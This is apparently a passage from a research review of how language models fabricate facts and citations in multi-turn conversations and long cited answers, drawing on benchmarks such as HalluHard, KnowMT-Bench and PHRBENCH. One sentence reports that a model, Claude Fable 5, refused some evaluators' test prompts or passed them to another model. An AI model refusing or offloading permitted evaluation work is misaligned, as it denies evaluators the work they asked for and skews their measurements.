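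The coding results support this explanation. Fan and colleagues observed that coding conversations start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling an unusual case. If carried errors or conversation length decided the trend, coding should have become worse too, since the model also rereads its own faulty code. Narrower requests evidently outweighed both effects, which suggests that the content of the questions can also raise the rate in law.

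The scoring may exaggerate the fall in coding, because a short fix contains fewer function calls than a whole program and so has fewer chances to fail.

Errors rise similarly when the questions come from real patients. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) gave five models the patients' questions, in order, from 238 conversations on a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn. GPT-5's average score fell 16.2 points from 75.2, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell 25.0 points from 72.3, while weaker models' scores stayed level or improved slightly. A wrong answer made another wrong answer 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely.

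That ratio may overstate how much errors carry over, because differences in difficulty between conversations could produce much of it. Suppose half the conversations are easy, with a 5% chance of a wrong answer at each turn, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. Even if no error affects the next answer, a wrong answer will follow another wrong one 56% of the time and a correct one 21% of the time, a ratio of 2.6. The patients also wrote their follow-ups in response to a physician's answer that the model had not seen, so some follow-ups may have fitted the model's own answers badly.

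### Planted errors in a simple task

Researchers can separate these causes by writing the model's earlier answers themselves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with a task that never gets harder. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the user named one word and the model added that word's number to a running total.

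Larger models kept the total correct for more turns. But even Qwen3-32B, which was nearly perfect on the first turn, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. If a model's accuracy per turn stays constant at p, its chance of a perfect record falls to s after this many turns:

ln(s) / ln(p)

If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, the chance of getting every turn right would have taken 69 turns to fall to 50%. Accuracy must therefore have dropped along the way, and the researchers' measurements for individual turns confirm this.

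To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest step, so a model that correctly added 12 to a wrong total counted as right. After an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

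Very large models running without reasoning, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so size largely solved the problem of length. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, an effect called self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with reasoning on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the preceding text. The system also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each new turn independently. The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning. Asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results,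 partly because they made mistakes while checking, but showing them only the most recent turns helped.

The running total resembles citation work only loosely. The dictionary and the user's words stay in the conversation, so a model that ignores its earlier answers still has all the information it needs. When a model is asked about a paper it only partly remembers, reasoning might stop it from imitating its earlier errors, but it would still have to recall what the paper found. The comparison is closer when the model can search, because it can then reopen the source. Another difference is that the effect in the experiment followed 99 earlier answers, whereas HalluHard's last answer follows two.

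Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. Many of the cases also involve a model repeating a useless action, which is quite different from citing a false source.

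### The same question after different histories

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used tasks much closer to cited research. The researchers asked 801 questions in medicine, finance and law that call for a paragraph-long answer, each both alone and at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. Because the final question is the same, any difference between the answers can't be due to a harder question.

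Most models did worse in conversation, but some of the changes were small. The researchers scored each answer against a reference answer. The factual score is based on supported and missing facts, and the hallucination score is based on contradictions. Qwen-2.5-7B's factual score fell from 19.9% to 17.7%, and its hallucination score rose from 3.5% to 3.8%. The hallucination scores are far below HalluHard's rates because an invented detail counts only if it contradicts the reference answer.

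Accuracy seemed to depend little on the length of the conversation history and more on its content. When Qwen-2.5-7B saw more of the earlier conversation, its factual score fell slightly and its hallucination score showed no clear trend. On 100 finance questions, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with human-written ones based on evidence. The model then did better than in an ordinary conversation, and also better than when it answered the question without any history, so the human-written answers must have added useful information as well as removed errors.

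A test with planted errors gives clearer evidence. Chen and colleagues chose 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well and without contradictions when each was asked alone. They then changed only the turn before the final question, inserting a statement that was true but unrelated, false and unrelated, or false and related to the question. GPT-4o's answers got worse in that order, and related falsehoods did by far the most harm. Some of the flawless first answers were probably lucky, which makes any later result look worse by comparison. But luck can't explain the differences between the three histories, so false content in a conversation seems to cause later errors.

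In ordinary conversations the link was weaker. The hallucination scores of earlier answers had a correlation of 0.25 with the score of the final answer, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Some of that correlation may come from differences in difficulty.

Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, but this doesn't show that they were better at resisting errors from earlier turns. Qwen-2.5-7B's factual score fell by 2.2 points from single questions to conversations, while the 32-billion-parameter version's fell by 0.9. Their hallucination scores rose about equally, by 0.3 and 0.35 points. These differences are tiny, but they match the running-total experiment, in which size helped with long conversations but not with self-conditioning. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, had no consistent advantage over comparable models without reasoning.

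Looking up sources at every turn almost removed the difference between asking a question in a conversation and asking it alone. With source lookup, Qwen-2.5-7B had a factual score of 41.0% in conversation and 40.8% on the question alone. Its hallucination scores were 2.0% and 1.9%, respectively.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Early guesses can also persist when a user explains a request gradually. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In a math problem, the user might first ask how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mention how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt.

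Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction was split across several turns than when they received it all at once. Putting the same pieces in one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so most of the drop came from spreading them across turns. The models tended to guess the missing details, give a complete answer too early and then rely on it too much.

Reasoning models did no better on average. OpenAI's o3 lost 36% of its score and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%. Their answers were about a third longer than the other models', and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

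The results look different on the one task that involved citations. The model had to summarize about twenty documents and was scored on how much relevant information it covered and how accurately it cited the documents.

| Model | Full instruction | Instruction in pieces | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30.7 | 26.5 | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.3 | 23.6 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 17.2 | 66% |
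| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9 | 10.6 | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 7.2 | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8 | 10.5 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6 | 3.4 | 45% |

Here o3 lost much less of its score than OpenAI's models without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which isn't classed as a reasoning model in the study, did almost as well, so reasoning may not be the cause. The evidence on size is mixed, because the larger Llama model kept more of its score than the smaller one, but GPT-4o kept slightly less than GPT-4o-mini.

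In a further test, on four tasks without citations, the simulated user gave the last piece of the request and then repeated all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 90.9 when the same pieces came in an opening message. The final request contained the same information both times, so the 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 18 points. A user who has refined a request over several turns may therefore get a better answer by starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message.

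*The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found a similar pattern in 18 models. It counted only questions that a model could solve when given all the clues at once. When the clues arrived one by one, models got 75.3% of these questions right if they had given no wrong answers along the way, and 34.6% if they had given four or more. Counting only solvable questions removes some of the differences in difficulty, but a model may still find some of these questions easier than others.

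Developers may be able to reduce carried-over errors by changing what a model reads. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing a model's earlier answers with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of its replies while using about an eighth as much text. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a short running memory instead of rereading everything. It became more accurate in conversations, and models trained this way beat ordinary ones even when both could read the full history. Resistance to earlier errors therefore depends partly on training, which a comparison of model sizes or effort settings may miss.

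### False statements from someone else

A false statement can also come from outside the model, for instance when a user misremembers a paper. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tested 18 models on 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and coding, adding either a true or a false statement to each question. Accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower with the false statements than with the true ones. Some of that gap may come from the true statements helping the models.

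The table shows selected results. The last column is the share of responses to false statements in which the model identified and corrected the error.

| Model | Accuracy, true statement | Accuracy, false statement | Share of accuracy lost | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 16% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 5% | 25.6% |
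| Qwen3 235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 19% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 31.9% | 7% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.4% | 40.9% | 15% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 27% | 3.7% |

*PHRBENCH* concludes that stronger models can be more vulnerable to false context. In the Qwen2.5 family, this is mainly because the larger model had more correct answers to lose, since both sizes lost about the same share of their correct answers. In the Qwen3 and Llama families, the larger models also lost a bigger share. These larger models corrected the false statement more often too, but that didn't always lead to the right answer. In 11 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of responses both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer.

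GPT-5.2 usually worked around the false statement without correcting it. This can be enough on an exam question, but a student who has misremembered a paper would not learn of the mistake.

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on medical conversations with false statements planted in the earlier turns, including in the assistant's own replies. For example, the test might change the assistant's advice for chest pain from calling an ambulance to resting at home, then have the patient ask how best to rest. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 16.5% of the checks on its replies, GPT-4.1 failed 35.7%, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed 45.4% and Llama 4 Scout failed 79.3%. Invented guidelines and papers were among the false statements that misled most models.

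R1's result is further evidence that a reasoning model can still go along with an earlier error. But Lu and colleagues did not compare these conversations with versions that lacked the planted statements, so the rates can't show how many failures those statements caused.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could take real conversations in which a model's first answer contained a false cited claim, and ask the same third question after three versions of each. The first version would keep the false claim. The second would replace it with a true claim of similar length, which experts could write. The third would keep the false claim, but the user would point out the mistake before asking the third question. Munnangi and Savage designed a similar control, with physicians' answers in place of the model's.

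The difference in failure rates between the false and clean versions would measure how much the error carries over. The corrected version would show whether pointing out a mistake is enough or the user should start again. Asking the third question with no history would measure the effect of the conversation itself. Researchers should also count repeats of the original error separately from new errors, because copying one false sentence is a smaller problem than becoming less reliable in general.

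Running every version at several tiers and effort settings would test the competing predictions. If citation work resembles the running-total task, the gap between the false and clean versions will stay the same at higher tiers and disappear when reasoning is turned on. If citation work is more like *PHRBENCH*, the gap may be wider at higher tiers. Repeating the test with search would show whether reasoning protects a model only when it can look up the correct information.

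The experiment would need more conversations than the 100 per subject that Fan and colleagues used. Suppose about half of all claims fail, the third answer in each conversation provides five claims, and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, researchers would need about 440 conversations for each version. With three versions, three tiers and three effort settings, that makes about 12,000 answers. At HalluHard's prices, the web searches needed to check them would cost about $130, not counting the cost of running the models.

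## Whether results on short questions predict results in cited conversations

Much of the evidence on model size and reasoning comes from questions with one short answer, such as Li's recall questions, SimpleQA, PersonQA and AA-Omniscience. Researchers disagree about whether these results carry over to long answers in which every statement needs a source. If the results don't carry over, much of that evidence is of little use for predicting fabrication in cited work.

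Error rates on short questions don't carry over to cited conversations. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA. That is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of the test's questions contain mistakes. Its successor GPT-5.2, also with reasoning and search, failed on 45.7% of its claims in HalluHard's three cited subjects.

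Length alone doesn't explain the gap. LongFact, an older test, also requires long answers, and the GPT-5 models can have error rates as low as around 1% on it without search. But LongFact covers subjects that many websites describe, and its usual checking software accepts a statement if Google results support it. HalluHard covers more obscure material, and a true statement also counts as an error if the cited source doesn't support it.

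A test with short questions could still be useful if it ranked models in the same order as a test with cited conversations, or if a change that improved results on one also improved results on the other.

### Three Claude models on both tests

Among three Claude models, the one that guessed most often on short questions reportedly fabricated least when it had to cite sources. On the original version of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5 had a reported guess rate of 64%, compared with about 42% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 39% for Claude Sonnet 5. On HalluHard without search, Fable 5 had a reported hallucination rate of about 51%, compared with about 60% for each of the others.

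Converting the guess rates into wrong answers removes most of the contradiction. Sonnet 5 failed to answer about 62 of every 100 questions correctly and guessed on 39% of those, giving about 24 wrong answers. Fable 5 failed on about 35 and guessed on 64% of them, giving about 22.

| Model | Correct | Guess rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given | HalluHard, no search |
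|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38% | 39% | 24% | 39% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 42% | 22% | 31% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 25% | 51% |

Fable 5 also has the lowest error rate on the questions it answered, the measure closest to HalluHard's hallucination rate. The results on Li's recall questions also fit this pattern, with Fable 5 scoring more than 10 points above the other two models, which scored almost the same.

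Results from three models are enough to disprove that a lower guess rate always means less fabrication in cited answers, but not to establish that models with higher guess rates generally fabricate less. Even if the two measures were unrelated, the model with the highest guess rate would have the lowest hallucination rate one time in three.

Fable 5's score on either test may also partly reflect answers from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations found that Fable 5 refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

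### HalluHard's short questions

High rates on HalluHard could mean that models readily invent things, or only that precise statements about obscure subjects are hard to get right. Fan and colleagues wrote their 350 short questions to investigate this. Geography, history and science had 50 questions each, all about extremely obscure or invented facts. Art and research had 100 each, half about real but little-known works and half about works that did not exist.

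The models abstained far more often on short questions than in long answers, and the subject made little difference. This suggests the same model can be cautious on a short question and much less cautious in an essay. However, the short questions also covered more obscure papers, which may explain some of the extra abstention. Half of HalluHard's research questions came from papers with more than 1,000 citations, while the real papers in the short test had fewer than 50. Asking about the same papers in both formats would separate the effect of format from the effect of obscurity.

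On these questions, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more and DeepSeek's model abstain less. The effect of reasoning training may therefore vary widely between developers, even though Kirichenko and colleagues found an average drop in abstention after it.

### Why half-known facts invite fabrication

The models gave more false answers about obscure real works than about invented ones. Each group had 50 questions, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but the gap appeared in both art and research, and Fan and colleagues describe it as pronounced.

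A model may make the most errors about papers it half knows, because it knows enough to attempt an answer but too little to usually get it right. Suppose training has taught a model to answer whenever it is at least 20% sure. It declines to name the author of an invented paper, about which it has no information. For an obscure real paper, it remembers the subject and the surnames of a few people in the field, which gives it a 30% chance of naming the author. It therefore answers, and is wrong 70% of the time. For a famous paper, its chance is 95%, so it is wrong only 5% of the time.

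Fan and colleagues cite a similar finding from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark by Bang and colleagues, in which models had learned enough to recognize things that did not exist. But Jung and Gonen found that six widely used models failed to abstain about a third of the time when asked what invented terms meant.

The difference may come from how the researchers made up the names. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names, so the invented ones may have been partly familiar to the models. A title that a student has misremembered is similar, because most of its words come from a real paper. If familiarity makes a model more likely to answer, a slightly wrong title may lead to fabrication more often than a completely fictitious one. Neither study tested this directly.

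### What a request for citations changes

A short question usually asks for one detail, chosen by the person who wrote it. In a cited answer, the amount of detail depends on the model, and each added detail can make the claim wrong. For instance, if the student from the opening example asks about SimpleQA again, the model might write that Wei and colleagues, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required answers that do not change over time and estimated that about 3% of the questions contain errors.

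All of that is true, but some parts are much harder to recall than others. The title appears in the reference list of every paper that cites the work, usually next to the authors' names. Fewer documents describe the rule about fixed answers, and fewer still are likely to mention the 3%. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the difficulty compounds if the model recalls each part independently.

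| Part of the claim | Chance the model has it right | Chance that a claim ending here fails |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 98% | 2% |
| Authors | 90% | 12% |
| Finding (answers must stay fixed) | 60% | 47% |
| Figure (3% of questions contain errors) | 25% | 87% |

On a short test of only who wrote the paper, this model would be right 90% of the time. With the same knowledge, it would get the full sentence wrong 87% of the time. Short questions about the 3% would predict this much better, but such a test would have to cover the contents of papers and not just who wrote them.

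HalluHard's coding results show a similar pattern. The judge looks for invented packages in install commands, invented packages or functions in imports, and invented functions or arguments in calls. Invented calls were the most common. For example, a model might call "read_jsonl" from pandas, a very popular Python package that has no such function. The package's name is like a paper's title, and the details of its functions are like the paper's contents. However, programs contain more calls than imports, so part of the difference may come from models having more chances to get calls wrong.

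The model in the table could cut its failure rate from 87% to 47% by leaving out the figure. Declining a short question means giving no answer, but here the model could decline one detail and still write a useful sentence. As Kalai and colleagues note, right-or-wrong marking doesn't reward declining. Someone comparing two draft answers may also prefer the one with the precise number unless they check it.

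HalluHard rewards omission, perhaps too much. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can improve its share of correct claims by saying less, and argue that sampling a fixed number of claims from each answer reduces this problem. Sampling stops long answers from dominating the results, but a model that makes only safe, general claims will still have a low hallucination rate. The same caution would lower its accuracy on AA-Omniscience, so the two tests can rank a cautious model differently even if it behaves the same way on both.

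HalluHard's claim-extraction software also keeps only claims with a citation. A model could therefore score well and still mislead readers if it cited its safest claims and left doubtful ones uncited.

### The case that short tests do predict

More capable models often do better on both kinds of test. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 without reasoning, for example, the guess rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 86% to 61%, and the average hallucination rate on HalluHard fell by 13 points. Both rates also fell with reasoning on.

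Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists scores for 14 of the 15 model configurations that Fan and colleagues tested without search, which allows a wider comparison. The table is ordered by mean hallucination rate in HalluHard's three cited subjects.

| Model | Correct | Guess rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given | HalluHard, cited subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
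| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 38% | 61% | 38% | 50% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 29% | 61% | 43% | 59% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 60% | 32% | 42% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 91% | 40% | 42% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 39% | 80% | 49% | 56% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 47% | 32% | 50% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 92% | 42% | 44% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 33% | 82% | 54% | 62% | 77.5% |
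| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 24% | 93% | 71% | 75% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 28% | 86% | 62% | 69% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18% | 88% | 72% | 80% | 82.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 29% | 90% | 64% | 69% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 26% | 22% | 55% | 85.2% |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 30% | 72% | 51% | 63% | 86.2% |

The settings match only approximately. For example, Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, while Fan and colleagues switched its reasoning off. The AA-Omniscience figures for the Claude models come from runs with reasoning on.

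A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these models, the correlations with HalluHard's hallucination rate are as follows.

| AA-Omniscience measure | All 14 | Without Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess rate | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 0.43 | 0.74 |
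| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Correct | −0.65 | −0.59 |

The guess rate is a poor predictor of fabrication in cited answers. Models that know more, and are right more often when they answer, tend to fabricate less on HalluHard. This supports the view that larger models fabricate less, since size mainly improves recall.

Haiku 4.5 accounts for much of the disagreement. It had the lowest guess rate of any model, 28%, when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test in November. But only one of the 14 configurations in the table, Kimi-K2-thinking, did worse in HalluHard's cited subjects. Haiku seems to lose much of the caution it shows on short questions when asked for a long answer with sources, and it then has little knowledge to draw on. A company that chose Haiku for legal research because of its low guess rate would have made a poor choice.

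These correlations are rough. With 14 independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.54 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and these aren't fully independent because three models appear twice. Using the Claude models' scores without reasoning changes each figure for the 14 by no more than 0.1. Even the best predictors have large exceptions. Gemini 3 Flash answered 54% of the short questions correctly and GPT-5.2 without reasoning only 29%, yet GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in the cited subjects was 10 percentage points lower.

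### Whether the benefit of reasoning carries over

In the same figures, reasoning improved OpenAI's models on both short questions and cited answers. With reasoning on, GPT-5's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell from 62% to 49% of all questions, and its hallucination rate in the cited subjects fell by about 6 points. GPT-5.2's wrong answers fell from 43% to 38%, and its hallucination rate fell by about 5 points.

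Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2 most on short questions, cutting its wrong answers from 71% to 54%, but its hallucination rate in the cited subjects fell by only 1 point. Anyone relying on the short test would have expected DeepSeek to improve most in those subjects too. One possible reason is that reasoning helped it recall single facts but not the contents of papers and guidelines, many of which it may never have stored.

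Short tests can also give conflicting results on whether reasoning makes a model more cautious. On AA-Omniscience, the share of questions that DeepSeek declined or answered only partly rose from 5% to 12% with reasoning on, while GPT-5.2's fell from 28% to 25%. In the short test by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 became more cautious with reasoning and DeepSeek became less cautious.

The choice of questions may explain GPT-5.2's results. AA-Omniscience contains many questions that the model can answer once it reasons, which leaves fewer for it to decline. Fan and colleagues asked about very obscure or invented things, where reasoning is more likely to reveal that the model doesn't know the answer. DeepSeek's results don't fit this explanation, so its training probably matters as well.
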